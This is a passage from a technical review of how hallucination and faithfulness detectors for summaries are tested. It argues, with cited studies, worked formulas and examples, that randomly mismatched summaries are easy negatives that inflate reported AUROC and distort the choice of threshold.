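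They trained three versions of the same model, one with each task and one with neither, and tested all three on both tasks. The last column is the average score on five standard language tests.

| Trained on | Accuracy on random passages | Accuracy on swapped order | Average on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.4% | 53.3% | 79.0 |
| Random passages | 90.5% | 52.0% | 79.2 |
| Swapped order | 78.9% | 86.5% | 80.1 |

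The model trained on random passages scored 90.5% on that task but did no better than guessing on swapped passages. The model trained on swapped passages transferred much better, but it still scored more than eleven points below the first model on random passages, so learning the harder distinction wasn't enough to fully learn the easier one. The gain on the other tests was only about one point.

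The experiment tested sentence order rather than factual support, and its models were small by current standards, but its design carries over well. A wrong number in a summary, like a swapped passage, leaves the topic unchanged, and a model can score over 90% on random negatives while being unable to detect negatives of this kind.

### Scorers trained on mismatched summaries

Bao and colleagues ran a closer test in the work that became *SueNes*. They trained models to score summaries, using several kinds of artificial negative examples, and compared the scores with human ratings. One kind, which they called cross-pairing, matched a document with the wrong summary. *End-to-end Semantics-based Summary Quality Assessment for Single-document Summarization* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2020), an early version of the work, credits the idea to the method of learning word vectors from random neighbours,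 while the final version credits next-sentence prediction.

In early tests, after training on 30,000 news articles with one matched and one mismatched summary each, the best classifier labeled 98.5% of CNN/DailyMail pairs correctly. Training on patents instead lowered that only to 97.5%, so what the classifier had learned was not specific to news. Simpler networks that represented the texts as plain word vectors scored 72.2% or less on the same articles, so the task isn't trivial for every design.

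The cross-paired scorer also did better than the other scorers on TAC2010, the set of human-rated news summaries. Its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.40 with a human rating of content, compared with 0.09 to 0.12 for scorers trained on summaries with words added, deleted or replaced. Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order, with 0 meaning no relation.

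The final version added two more sets of ratings and a new kind of negative, made by deleting whole sentences from a summary. Cross-pairing now did worse on every set, and Bao and colleagues moved it to an appendix. The ranges below cover scorers trained on legislative bills, scientific papers and patents.

| Human ratings | Cross-pairing | Sentence deletion |
|---|---|---|
| TAC2010, content | 0.33 to 0.38 | 0.41 to 0.49 |
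| Newsroom, informativeness | 0.50 to 0.57 | 0.69 to 0.75 |
| Newsroom, relevance | 0.49 to 0.57 | 0.59 to 0.65 |
| RealSumm, reworded summaries | −0.06 | 0.26 to 0.34 |
| RealSumm, copied sentences | −0.08 to −0.05 | 0.01 to 0.13 |

The cross-paired scorers did fairly well on Newsroom, but their scores had no useful relation to the ratings on RealSumm. The difference probably comes from the summaries in each set. *Newsroom* (2018) had people rate summaries of 60 articles by seven systems of very uneven quality. Average informativeness ran from 3.98, for copying the first three sentences, down to 2.09, for a network that wrote everything in its own words. That network's summaries had very little in common with the human-written ones, with a ROUGE score for single words of 5.9, compared with 26.0 for the best trained system. When some summaries are that bad, a scorer that only measures whether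 a summary is about the article can still rank many of them correctly.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020) introduced RealSumm, a collection of summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles from 25 of the best systems of the time. Nearly all of these summaries would have been on topic, so a scorer that had learned only to recognize the topic would give them all high marks, and the small differences between its scores would be mostly noise. The correlation of −0.06 is consistent with this.

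The comparison doesn't measure faithfulness directly, though, because RealSumm's ratings measure coverage. Bhandari and colleagues broke each human-written reference summary into short facts, about 10.5 on average, and asked crowdworkers which of them a reader could infer from the system's summary. In one example about a football match, the system's summary conveyed seven of the reference's 13 facts, including that Bayern Munich had beaten Porto 6–1, but left out the rest, including that Bayern had reached the semi-finals. Leaving out a fact lowers the rating without making anything in the summary false. A summary that conveyed all 13 facts but also included an invented injury would still get full marks.

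Sentence deletion also had an unfair advantage on this measure because it trains scorers directly on incomplete coverage. Part of its lead over cross-pairing may reflect that match between training and test. Bao and colleagues' method of swapping in sentences from other summaries helps separate this explanation from the effect of off-topic text, because it both removes content and adds material on another topic. On the reworded RealSumm summaries, scorers trained this way had Pearson correlations, which compare the scores themselves instead of their ranks, between −0.07 and 0.07. So removing content during training wasn't enough to teach coverage when off-topic sentences made the loss easy to detect.

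The Newsroom question on relevance comes closer to measuring faithfulness, since raters judged whether details in the summary were consistent with details in the article. Cross-pairing reached 0.49 to 0.57 on this question. But the systems' average scores for relevance and informativeness rise and fall together, so raters may partly have been rewarding the same overall quality on both questions. None of these ratings isolates the case of an on-topic summary with one false detail.

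### Surface features in existing detectors

Most detectors don't train on mismatched pairs alone, so they don't necessarily share this weakness. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace tested how much of the detectors' success crude features could explain. They trained a small neural network on human labels from some datasets and tested it on others. Its only inputs were a few measurements, including how many word pairs and names the summary shared with its source, how similar their sentence embeddings were, how many new words the summary contained, and how much shorter it was than the source.

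On summaries of documents, this network scored about as well as SummaC, QuestEval and UniEval, a model trained to grade text by answering yes-or-no questions. It beat them on summaries of dialogues. It fell behind two newer classifiers, AlignScore and MiniCheck, and a GPT-4 judge. A detector could therefore match the weaker detectors' scores by relying on overlap and length, even on errors that summarizers had made naturally, though the paper points out that the result doesn't prove those detectors work this way.

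To look for a causal link, Ramprasad and Wallace edited summaries and measured how the scores changed. They began with summaries that people had labelled inconsistent and then minimally corrected. Scores from AlignScore, MiniCheck and the GPT-4 judge rose most after the corrections, while QuestEval's average didn't change. Next they left the errors in place and added an irrelevant sentence from the source. Most detectors' scores rose significantly, often by as much as for a real correction or more. Adding a true sentence naturally raises an average over sentences, so some detectors may be working as designed. But the summary still contains the false statement, so the higher score is a worse guide for a user who wants to find unfaithful summaries.

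In another experiment, they added phrases containing no facts to the summaries. One was the incomplete sentence "the document discusses", and another was a statement that the summary agreed with the document. Most of the trained detectors scored the padded summaries 0.1 to 0.15 higher. In one hand-picked case, MiniCheck scored a claim that water has "structural memory" at 0.005, then at 0.49 with one of these phrases added. It scored the phrase alone at 0.98. A summarizer would rarely produce such text unless someone had trained it to raise the detector's score.

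The GPT-4 judge was least affected by the padding and the harmless edits, although it lowered its scores when a summary used a negative to express the same meaning. When the source contradicted what the model had learned in training, the judge often relied on that training instead. It can therefore misjudge whether a source supports a summary even if it correctly judges whether the two are related.

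Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, repeated the harmless edits on science fiction stories, legal judgments and sets of scientific papers. All six detectors' scores changed to some degree even though the meaning stayed the same. MiniCheck's scores changed least, though negation affected them too, especially in legal text. AlignScore's scores dropped sharply when they paraphrased legal summaries.

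They also measured each summary sentence's average similarity to all the sentences in its source. The detectors became less reliable as that similarity increased. A sentence that resembles much of a long document is closely related to it, but the evidence for the sentence may be scattered over many passages. A detector that looks for one good match can easily find a passage that is similar but doesn't support the sentence.

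Some detectors have trouble even judging relatedness. Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026), in *Information Satisfaction*, added up to five sentences from other papers, one at a time, to human-written summaries of scientific papers. ROUGE fell with each added sentence, as expected, because it compared each altered summary with the original. BERTScore, the question-based score SummaQA and the word-guessing score BLANC showed no measurable trend.

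The language-model judges were inconsistent. With Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, only two scores fell reliably as the off-topic sentences accumulated: a coherence rating and FActScore, which splits a summary into single facts and checks each against the source. The model's overall ratings of consistency and relevance did not. With a smaller judge, Prometheus-7B, a largely different set of scores fell reliably, including relevance. Both models are well behind the best judges available in late 2026. The altered summaries also still began with a complete and accurate summary of the right paper, so they were harder to reject than a mismatched pair.

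## How far random mismatches lie from real summary errors

A mismatched summary gets nearly everything wrong, which summarizers rarely do. A typical bad summary is about the right document but gets a name or number wrong, or adds a detail the document doesn't contain.

### What summarizers get wrong

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) divided summary errors into seven types in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*. The examples here apply those types to the Ghent bridge item.

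| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The action or relation | The council refused to close the Meadow Bridge to cars. |
| Entity | Who or what is involved | Bruges will close the Meadow Bridge to cars. |
| Circumstance | A time, place or similar detail | Ghent will close the Meadow Bridge to cars for eight weeks. |
| Coreference | What a pronoun refers to | Engineers found cracks in the bridge. They then voted to close it to cars. |
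| Discourse link | The order or cause that connects two statements | Engineers found cracks in the bridge after the council closed it to cars. |
| Out of article | The document gives no basis for the statement | Repairs will cost two million euros. |
| Grammatical | The sentence is too garbled to have a clear meaning | The bridge cars cracks have voted closed. |

Crowdworkers labelled 2,250 summaries by the neural summarizers of the time, with three people judging each sentence. They found at least one error in 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of the XSum ones. The most common errors were entity and coreference errors on CNN/DailyMail, and out-of-article and entity errors on XSum. The best models made fewer predicate, entity and circumstance errors than their predecessors, so coreference and link errors made up a larger share of their mistakes. The error rates are now outdated,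 but the same types of error still occur.

A mismatched summary consists almost entirely of out-of-article statements, which readers can't verify from the article. Such errors are common in real summaries too, but those summaries are usually about the right events otherwise. Pagnoni and colleagues also found that BERTScore agreed with human judgments mainly because it detected out-of-article statements. It was much worse at detecting wrong predicates, entities and circumstances. ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest sequence of words two texts share, correlated negatively with judgments of those errors. Both scores therefore do best on the type of error that dominates mismatched summaries.

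*RAGTruth*'s annotators instead labeled each faulty passage as either a conflict with the source or baseless information, and as either evident or subtle. A wrong number or misspelled name is an evident conflict, while a word that changes the severity of an event is a subtle one. Invented details are evident baseless information, while inferred feelings or assumptions are subtle. Belikova and Rykov match categories across many such schemes and treat baseless information as a counterpart of out-of-article errors, though they warn that the categories don't correspond exactly.

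The dataset contains 17,790 responses in which six models from 2023 answered questions, described businesses or summarized news. Baseless information was much more common than conflict, and a large share of both was evident. But an evident error can be small. In one example, the source recommended weeks 20 to 32 of pregnancy for a 3D ultrasound and weeks 24 to 30 for the best pictures. A model gave weeks 20 to 32 for the best pictures, which the annotators marked as an evident conflict. Both numbers appear in the source, so a check for shared numbers would miss the mistake.

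In the news data, usually only a small part of a faulty summary was wrong. Of 5,658 summaries, 1,686 (30%) contained a hallucination. Annotators marked 2,072 faulty passages in these, or about 1.2 per faulty summary, and the summaries averaged roughly 110 words. The errors tended to come near the end and were more frequent for long articles, with 0.44 per summary for the longest third and 0.29 for the shortest. The models differed greatly, with GPT-3.5 hallucinating in 6% of its news summaries and Mistral-7B in 65%.

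### How often recent models make such errors

Ding and colleagues, who found hallucinations in about 6% of GPT-5's summary sentences, labelled 2,044 sentences written by a mix of older and newer models. About 14% were unfaithful. Fabrications made up 11% of all sentences, so contradictions made up only about 3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest share of unfaithful sentences at 3%, and the small model Qwen3-8B had the highest at 29%. One article previewed a fight in which José Aldo would make the eighth defence of his featherweight title, against Conor McGregor. A model's summary called it McGregor's eighth defence. The names, the number and the event were all in the article, but the model attached the number to the wrong man.

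These rates may be higher than a user would see on ordinary text, because the documents came from a benchmark that favours passages on which detectors disagree. The way errors were distributed within summaries is more informative. An unfaithful sentence hardly changed the chance that the next one would be unfaithful too. If errors were fully independent at a rate of 14%, all the sentences of a five-sentence summary would be unfaithful with probability

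$$0.14^5 \approx 0.00005$$

or about once in 19,000 summaries. The calculation leaves out breakdowns that ruin a whole text at once, but it suggests that ordinary errors will almost never add up to something like a mismatched summary.

Public leaderboards usually report the share of summaries that contain any hallucination, rather than the share of sentences. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) presents results from a language-model judge whose prompt includes human-annotated examples. The hallucination rates range from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B, with GPT-4.1 at 11.9%. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reports rates from another leaderboard, run by the company Vectara, of 2.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% for Grok 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 6.7% with FaithJudge, so the choice of articles and judge can more than double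 a model's apparent rate.

Vectara later introduced a harder set of articles to challenge models such as GPT-5. Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on this set in March 2026. These rates are higher than the older ones mainly because the test is harder, so they don't show that models have become less faithful. Automated detectors produce all these leaderboard rates, so the rates include the detectors' mistakes. The leading developers have since released newer models.

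Leaderboard rates don't show which errors are hardest to notice, but *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) gives some evidence for summaries of conversations. It tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B as judges, and all three struggled with sentences that changed the meaning of what someone had said. The researchers suspect that the models tolerate such changes more than the annotators did, and they describe their labels as moderately harsh. Some of the judges' misses may therefore be disagreements about how much change is acceptable.

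### Cases where detectors disagree

For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) chose summaries that detectors find difficult. They took summaries that ten language models had written for Vectara's leaderboard, ran five detectors on them, and kept source passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. After they removed noisy and self-contradictory passages, 660 summaries of 66 passages remained.

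Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the faulty parts of each summary. They labeled clear hallucinations "unwanted" if they contradicted the passage or if neither the passage nor outside facts supported them. They labeled unsupported content "benign" if a reader would accept it, such as a well-known fact, and "questionable" if reasonable people might differ on it. Even specialists often missed errors. Their independent judgments sometimes agreed no more than chance would predict, though agreement rose considerably after they discussed their differences.

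GPT-4o produced unwanted hallucinations in 39% of the selected summaries and Command-R in 74%. Bao and colleagues point out that these rates apply only to the difficult cases they chose.

The selection method also limits how well detectors can do. If five detectors split three to two on a summary, either three or two of them are right, so their average accuracy on it is 60% or 40%. Partly for this reason, the twelve detectors in the final comparison had balanced accuracies between 45% and 58%. But the cases seem to be hard for other detectors too, since three versions of MiniCheck, which had no part in the selection, scored only 51% to 55%.

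Detectors that work at all should agree on nearly every mismatched pair, so this procedure would filter out almost all of them. Bao and colleagues excluded obvious hallucinations because automatic systems can already detect them. FaithBench is therefore harder than a representative sample of natural errors, while a set of mismatched pairs is much easier.

### Random summaries and small errors on one scale

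Gabriel and colleagues, who proposed a random summary as a minimum standard for detectors, also tested small errors. They took 500 documents with reference summaries from each of three datasets: XSum, CNN/DailyMail and SAMSum, which consists of written conversations. They inserted up to one, two or three errors into each reference summary.

Entity errors replaced a name with another from the same document or from elsewhere in the dataset, or changed a pronoun. Non-entity errors negated a verb or replaced an adjective with its opposite. The team chose error types that they had also found in summaries by models, where the common types accounted for 96% of all errors. The unaltered reference served as the upper bound and the random summary as the lower one. These are some of the average scores on XSum:

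| Summary | FEQA | SummaQA (F1) | BERTScore | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 27.87 | 4.48 | 83.76 | 10.61 |
| One entity error | 23.20 | 3.80 | 83.53 | 10.49 |
| Three entity errors | 15.81 | 3.13 | 83.21 | 10.33 |
| One non-entity error | 26.94 | 4.31 | 83.56 | 10.76 |
| Three non-entity errors | 26.06 | 4.14 | 83.26 | 10.92 |
| Random summary | 1.18 | 0.26 | 80.08 | 5.44 |

The score from FEQA, a question-answering detector, falls 26.69 points from the reference summary to the random one. One entity error lowers the score by 4.67 points, or 17% of that drop, and one non-entity error lowers it by 0.93 points, or 3%.

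The table makes the small errors look even smaller than they were, because "one error" is a maximum. The program couldn't always find a suitable word to change, and on XSum it altered only 59% of the summaries in the first entity condition and 48% in the first non-entity condition. If the unaltered summaries kept their original scores, the average loss per altered summary was

$$\frac{4.67}{0.588} \approx 7.9 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.93}{0.483} \approx 1.9$$

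points. Those losses are 30% and 7% of the distance to a random summary. Reversing the meaning of a verb or adjective therefore still had only a small effect on FEQA. The other datasets gave similar results. Three non-entity errors covered about 5% of the distance on CNN/DailyMail and 6% on SAMSum, before any such correction.

ROUGE-1, which here counts the single words that a summary shares with its document, drops by half for a random summary. But on XSum it rises as non-entity errors accumulate, reaching 10.92 with three. This is probably because negating a verb adds words like "did" and "not", which are likely to occur somewhere in a news article. The false Summary B scored higher than the faithful Summary A on word overlap for the same reason. The effect depends on the texts, since the score rose by only 0.05 points on CNN/DailyMail and fell on SAMSum. On XSum, a tester who tried only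 random summaries would conclude that ROUGE-1 separates good summaries from bad, and would miss that it scores some false summaries above true ones.

Gabriel and colleagues measured each detector's sensitivity by correlating the number of inserted errors with its average score. FEQA got −1.00 for both kinds of error on XSum. This is limited evidence of sensitivity, because the correlation comes from only three averages and doesn't measure how far the scores fall. A detector whose average score fell by 0.01 with each added error would also get −1.00.

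They then annotated 250 summaries each for XSum and SAMSum, all written by the language model T5, for natural errors. A sound detector's scores should fall as the number of errors rises, so the correlation should be negative.

| Detector | XSum: correlation with errors | SAMSum: correlation with errors |
|---|---|---|
| FEQA | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| SummaQA (F1) | −0.12 | −0.14 |
| BERTScore | −0.17 | 0.03 |
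| ROUGE-1 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

FEQA's correlation on XSum was 0.04, but with 250 summaries the margin of error is about 0.12 either way, so the true value could be weakly negative, though probably not strongly so. Noisy labels may also have pulled the correlations toward zero. In a trial on 30 XSum summaries, agreement among three annotators was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and a single annotator labelled the rest. FEQA may therefore have been somewhat better at finding natural errors than its correlation suggests. Even so, it had little or no measurable ability to rank real summaries by their errors, although it scored references more than twenty times as high as random text.

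A current language-model judge would probably detect many of the negated verbs. The experiment is still useful for its design, which lets researchers compare a detector's response to a small error with its response to an unrelated summary.

### Real failures that resemble mismatched pairs

Some systems produce text unrelated to its source. The best evidence comes from machine translation, where researchers call such output detached. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) gives an example of a fully detached translation, in which a German sentence inviting guests to move into their rooms, open the windows and enjoy the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful." A strongly detached translation keeps some connection to the source, as when a complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm became a description of a hotel in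 the city centre.

Researchers trained a German-to-English model and searched its translations of about 1.3 million sentences held out from training. Professional translators annotated 3,415 of these translations, mostly ones that automatic methods had rated as suspicious, and found 118 that were fully detached and 90 that were strongly detached. Dividing 118 by 1.3 million gives about one in 11,000, which is only a lower bound because the translators read a small fraction of the output. Earlier studies reported that 0.2% to 2% of translations were hallucinated in some way, but often with noisier data or weaker models. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) also describes hallucinations as infrequent in translations of natural text.

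The 118 fully detached translations contained only 44 different texts, because the model gave the same output for several sources. Four of the 44 were exact copies of human translations in the training data, so the system had itself created mismatched pairs by giving one sentence the human translation of another. Many of the others contained long fragments that occurred often in training.

These failures are also a good reason to keep mismatched pairs in a test. COMET-QE, a model that rates translations without a human reference, missed almost all the fully detached translations. Yet on less severe errors it did about as well as a related model that used a reference. Another detector, trained on translations with a few replaced words, was one of the worst at finding hallucinations. A tester can't assume that a detector that catches small errors will also catch very large ones. Guerreiro and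 colleagues suggest that rating models like COMET-QE are trained on too few bad translations.

Detachment may be more common when a system knows the source language poorly but writes the target language well. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, studied this risk in translation from Sinhala to English. As a control, they paired faithful translations with the wrong Sinhala sentences. Their detector flagged 100% of these mismatched pairs and 4.5% of the correct pairs. On the output of eight translation systems, it flagged between 3% and 29% of 1,485 sentences. Nobody checked those flags by hand, and the detector also responds to small errors, so the true rate of detachment could be far lower. All of this evidence concerns single sentences, and summarizers may not become detached at similar rates.

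Retrieval can also lead to a mismatch. Suppose someone asks an assistant about the Meadow Bridge in Ghent, and its search tool returns a story about a bridge in Bruges. If the assistant summarizes that story accurately, a detector that receives the same story should pass the summary. The detector could flag the mistake only by comparing the summary with the right document. Even then, both texts would be about a bridge in a Belgian city, because search tools choose documents that resemble the query. Random reassignment would produce a pair that is much easier to tell apart. *RAGTruth* can't show how often retrieval causes these mismatches, because its annotators compared each response with the passages the model had received.

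Mixed-up records resemble the test more closely. If a hospital's software files a summary under the wrong patient's name, a faithful summary ends up attached to someone else's record. Datasets of hallucinations don't capture how often this happens, because annotators see the original source and the mistake occurs after the summary is written. Random reassignment would imitate the mix-up well if the two patients had little in common. Two patients on the same ward with the same diagnosis would be much harder to tell apart, since their records might differ only in ages, dates and doses.

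Some of FaithBench's source passages create a different kind of mix-up by combining information about two unrelated people in the same profession, to get a model to credit one with the other's achievements. A summary with this error is on topic, and every name in it appears in the source, so a detector has to check which facts belong to which person.

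## How easy negatives inflate a detector's score

Mismatched pairs leave out the small, on-topic errors that summarizers mostly make. This distorts both the AUROC a tester reports and the threshold a user chooses based on the test.

### AUROC averages over kinds of negative

AUROC compares random faithful examples with random negatives. When a test set has several kinds of negative, a random negative belongs to kind $k$ with probability $w_k$, the share of the negatives that are of that kind. Therefore

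$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_k w_k \, \text{AUROC}_k$$

where $\text{AUROC}_k$ compares the faithful examples with the negatives of kind $k$ only. The formula is exact if every comparison uses the same faithful examples.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.99 on mismatched pairs and 0.65 on subtle errors. If 2% of the errors it meets in use resemble mismatched pairs and the rest are subtle, its AUROC in use is

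$$0.02 \times 0.99 + 0.98 \times 0.65 \approx 0.657$$

A tester who used only mismatched pairs would report an AUROC of 0.99 for the first detector. The test could also favour the wrong detector. Suppose a second detector has an AUROC of 0.90 on mismatched pairs and 0.75 on subtle errors. The test would rank it below the first, even if the first scored under 0.75 on subtle errors.

| Mismatched pairs as a share of negatives | First detector | Second detector |
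|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.990 | 0.900 |
| 50% | 0.820 | 0.825 |
| 10% | 0.684 | 0.765 |
| 2% | 0.657 | 0.753 |

The first detector wins easily on mismatched pairs alone, but the second would be more useful with almost any real summarizer.

Adding some subtle errors to the test set doesn't solve the problem if the tester reports only one overall figure. If 90% of the errors are mismatched pairs and the overall AUROC is 0.95, the AUROC on subtle errors could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.0. If the two kinds are equally common and the overall AUROC is 0.82, the AUROC on subtle errors must be at least 0.64, because the mismatched pairs can contribute at most 0.5 to the total.

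Real results follow the same arithmetic. Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, asked language models trivia questions three times each and used disagreement among the answers as a sign of hallucination. They called a question hallucinated if none of the three answers was right, then separated the cases where the model mostly repeated one wrong answer from those where its answers varied. For the model LLaDA on the TriviaQA dataset, the AUROC was 0.506 on repeated errors, which made up 77.4% of all errors, and 0.963 on varying ones. The weighted average is 0.609, which after rounding matches the 0.61 the paper reports for all errors together. The paper's figures for LLaDA on two other datasets fit the formula equally well.

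The formula also gives an overall value for a second model, Dream.

| Model, on TriviaQA | AUROC, repeated errors | AUROC, varying errors | Share of errors repeated | AUROC, all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 0.506 | 0.963 | 77.4% | 0.61 |
| Dream | 0.511 | 0.881 | 30.3% | 0.77 (calculated) |

The detector is no better than chance at finding either model's repeated errors, and it is worse at finding Dream's varying errors than LLaDA's. Its overall AUROC is still much higher for Dream because Dream repeats its errors less often.

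The gap between the two kinds of error is partly circular, because agreement among answers defined the groups and the detector measured disagreement among those answers. When Darshan and colleagues switched to measures that didn't reuse the grouping, the gap shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29. The weighted average holds regardless of how the groups were formed.

Subtle errors also vary in difficulty. The detectors in *BUMP* were generally best at spotting names that didn't occur in the article, and most had trouble with wrong actions or relations built from the article's own words. An AUROC of 0.65 on "subtle errors" could therefore be an average of good results on some types of error and bad results on others.

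### Thresholds set on mismatched pairs

Flagging summaries with a detector also requires a threshold, and a threshold that works on mismatched pairs may be useless for catching other errors. In another invented example, a detector's scores are normally distributed for each kind of summary, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average score is 0.8 for faithful summaries, 0.7 for subtly wrong ones and 0.1 for mismatched ones.

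The detector can partly separate subtle errors from faithful summaries. The difference between two random scores, one from each group, has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.141$. With $\Phi$ for the standard normal distribution function,

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{subtle}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.8 - 0.7}{0.141}\right) \approx 0.76$$

A tester with equal numbers of matched and mismatched pairs would get the highest accuracy from a threshold of 0.45, halfway between 0.8 and 0.1. The share of subtle errors that score below 0.45 is

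$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.45 - 0.7}{0.1}\right) = \Phi(-2.5) \approx 0.006$$

| Threshold | Mismatched pairs caught | Subtle errors caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 99.98% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 0.64 | over 99.99% | 27% | 5% |
| 0.75 | over 99.99% | 69% | 31% |
| 0.86 | over 99.99% | 95% | 73% |

If 2% of real errors resemble mismatched pairs, a threshold of 0.45 would catch only about 2.6% of all errors, and most of those would be the ones that resemble mismatched pairs. On mismatched pairs alone, however, the first row looks best, and the others seem to add false alarms for no benefit.

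A user can avoid this by choosing the threshold from faithful summaries alone. Someone who can tolerate false alarms on 5% of them would set it at about 0.64, whatever the negatives are. The test would still need realistic errors to measure how many the detector catches, and the faithful summaries would have to resemble those the detector will check in use.

The average scores from Gabriel and colleagues suggest that real detectors have the same problem. On XSum, the midpoint between BERTScore's average for reference summaries and its average for a random summary is 81.92. Summaries with up to three inserted errors averaged at least 83.21, so the typical one would pass a cutoff set at the midpoint. The same is true of BERTScore on the other two datasets, and of the question-answering detectors FEQA and SummaQA on all three. Because these are averages, some individual summaries may have fallen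 below the midpoint.

### Sinha's experiment

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, reported a dramatic contrast between swapped answers and other hallucinations. The paper tested a detector for answers based on retrieved documents, in which a higher score means a more suspect answer, the opposite of the convention used so far. The detector gives equal weight to three measures:

- the distance between the embeddings of the answer and the most similar document;
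- the lack of entailment for the answer's least supported sentence;
- the share of the answer's content words with no similar word in the documents.

Sinha set the threshold by conformal prediction, a method for controlling how often a detector misses hallucinations. It takes several hundred answers known to be hallucinated, sorts them by score and places the threshold so that about 5% fall below it. With 595 examples, the threshold is the 30th lowest score. The detector should then catch about 95% of new hallucinations, provided they come from the same distribution as the examples. A threshold set this way on swapped answers would therefore guarantee that catch rate only for new swapped answers.

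| Dataset | Source of the hallucinations | Hallucinations caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT, on request | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Natural errors by six models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | Natural errors by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |

On HaluEval, the detector flagged every faithful answer but only 94.5% of the hallucinated ones, so it did slightly worse than flagging answers at random. When the target was lowered to catching 80% of hallucinations, the detector still flagged 90% of faithful answers.

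GPT-4o-mini, prompted as a judge, caught 67% of HaluEval's hallucinations with a false alarm rate of 7%. Sinha estimates that the embedding-based detector would have a false alarm rate of about 78% if it caught the same share. The paper concludes that real hallucinations are so similar to their sources that embeddings can't detect them, and that detecting them takes reasoning.

Sinha recalculated the threshold for each dataset, getting 0.474 on Natural Questions and 0.060 on HaluEval, so the experiment doesn't directly test how a threshold from one dataset performs on the other. The published averages and spreads allow a rough estimate. On HaluEval, hallucinated answers scored 0.332 on average, with a spread of 0.14, and faithful answers scored 0.302, with a spread of 0.12. If the spreads are standard deviations and the scores are roughly normal, the Natural Questions threshold would catch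 about 16% of HaluEval's hallucinations and wrongly flag about 8% of its faithful answers.

### Whether the negatives explain the contrast

The results fit the idea that mismatches are easy because similarity alone is enough to detect them. But the four datasets differ in much more than their negatives. For example, the detector gave faithful answers much higher hallucination scores on HaluEval than on Natural Questions, averaging 0.302 and 0.110 respectively.

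To show roughly how much this matters, the table gives the AUROC under the same normal approximation for each combination of faithful and hallucinated answers from the two datasets.

| | Swapped answers from Natural Questions | Hallucinations from HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful answers from Natural Questions | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Faithful answers from HaluEval | 0.94 | 0.56 |

Replacing only the hallucinations or only the faithful answers lowers the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.94, while replacing both lowers it to 0.56. These combinations are hypothetical, and scores from one dataset may not be comparable with scores from another. Still, they suggest that the type of hallucination explains only part of the difference.

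Length may be one reason for the difference, because HaluEval's faithful answers are much shorter than its hallucinated ones. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that length alone often detects hallucinations as well as more sophisticated methods. The embedding of a one-name faithful answer may be unlike that of a whole passage, while the embedding of a long hallucinated answer that repeats the passage's vocabulary may be closer. This could explain why some hallucinated answers, but no faithful ones, scored below the threshold of 0.060.

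Sinha describes HaluEval's errors as real hallucinations, but ChatGPT wrote them on request, and such errors can be very easy to catch for a detector trained on similar examples. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a Mistral-7B model on each of several datasets and tested it on held-out examples from the same dataset. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.996 on HaluEval. On natural errors, it was only 0.671 for *RAGTruth*'s question-answering examples and 0.663 for the paper's own dataset. Although HaluEval is nearly impossible for Sinha's detector, it is nearly trivial for a trained one, so it can't represent hard errors in general.

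Embeddings also carry some signal about HaluEval's errors. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) compares each answer's embedding with those of the question and the source passage. The score is the angle between answer and question divided by the angle between answer and passage, so it is low when the answer stays close to the question. On 10,000 HaluEval examples, the score averaged 1.180 for grounded answers and 0.910 for hallucinated ones, and the AUROC averaged 0.805 across five embedding models. Some of this difference may come from the way ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers, since Marín warns that errors made on request carry traces of the instruction. But the result rules out the claim that the signal can't be detected from embeddings.

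A training set can also teach a detector to recognize who wrote a text. HaluEval's clean answers, unlike its hallucinated ones, come from an existing question dataset. *Lost in Speech* (2026) tested for this by having a language model rewrite 290 truthful articles while preserving every fact. One detector, trained on synthetic hallucinations, flagged 35.2% of the truthful originals and all of the rewrites. Another flagged 58.6% of the rewrites and 89.3% of synthetic hallucinations, so it had learned something about truth as well as authorship.

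Sinha's paper also describes its swapped answers in two different ways. The data description presents them as plausible wrong answers from questions on the same topic, but the discussion says they are semantically distant from the documents and trivial to detect. The swapped answers' average score of 0.493, compared with 0.332 for HaluEval's hallucinations, fits the second description better. If the swaps were on the same topic, though, the result would come from a harder test than random reassignment.

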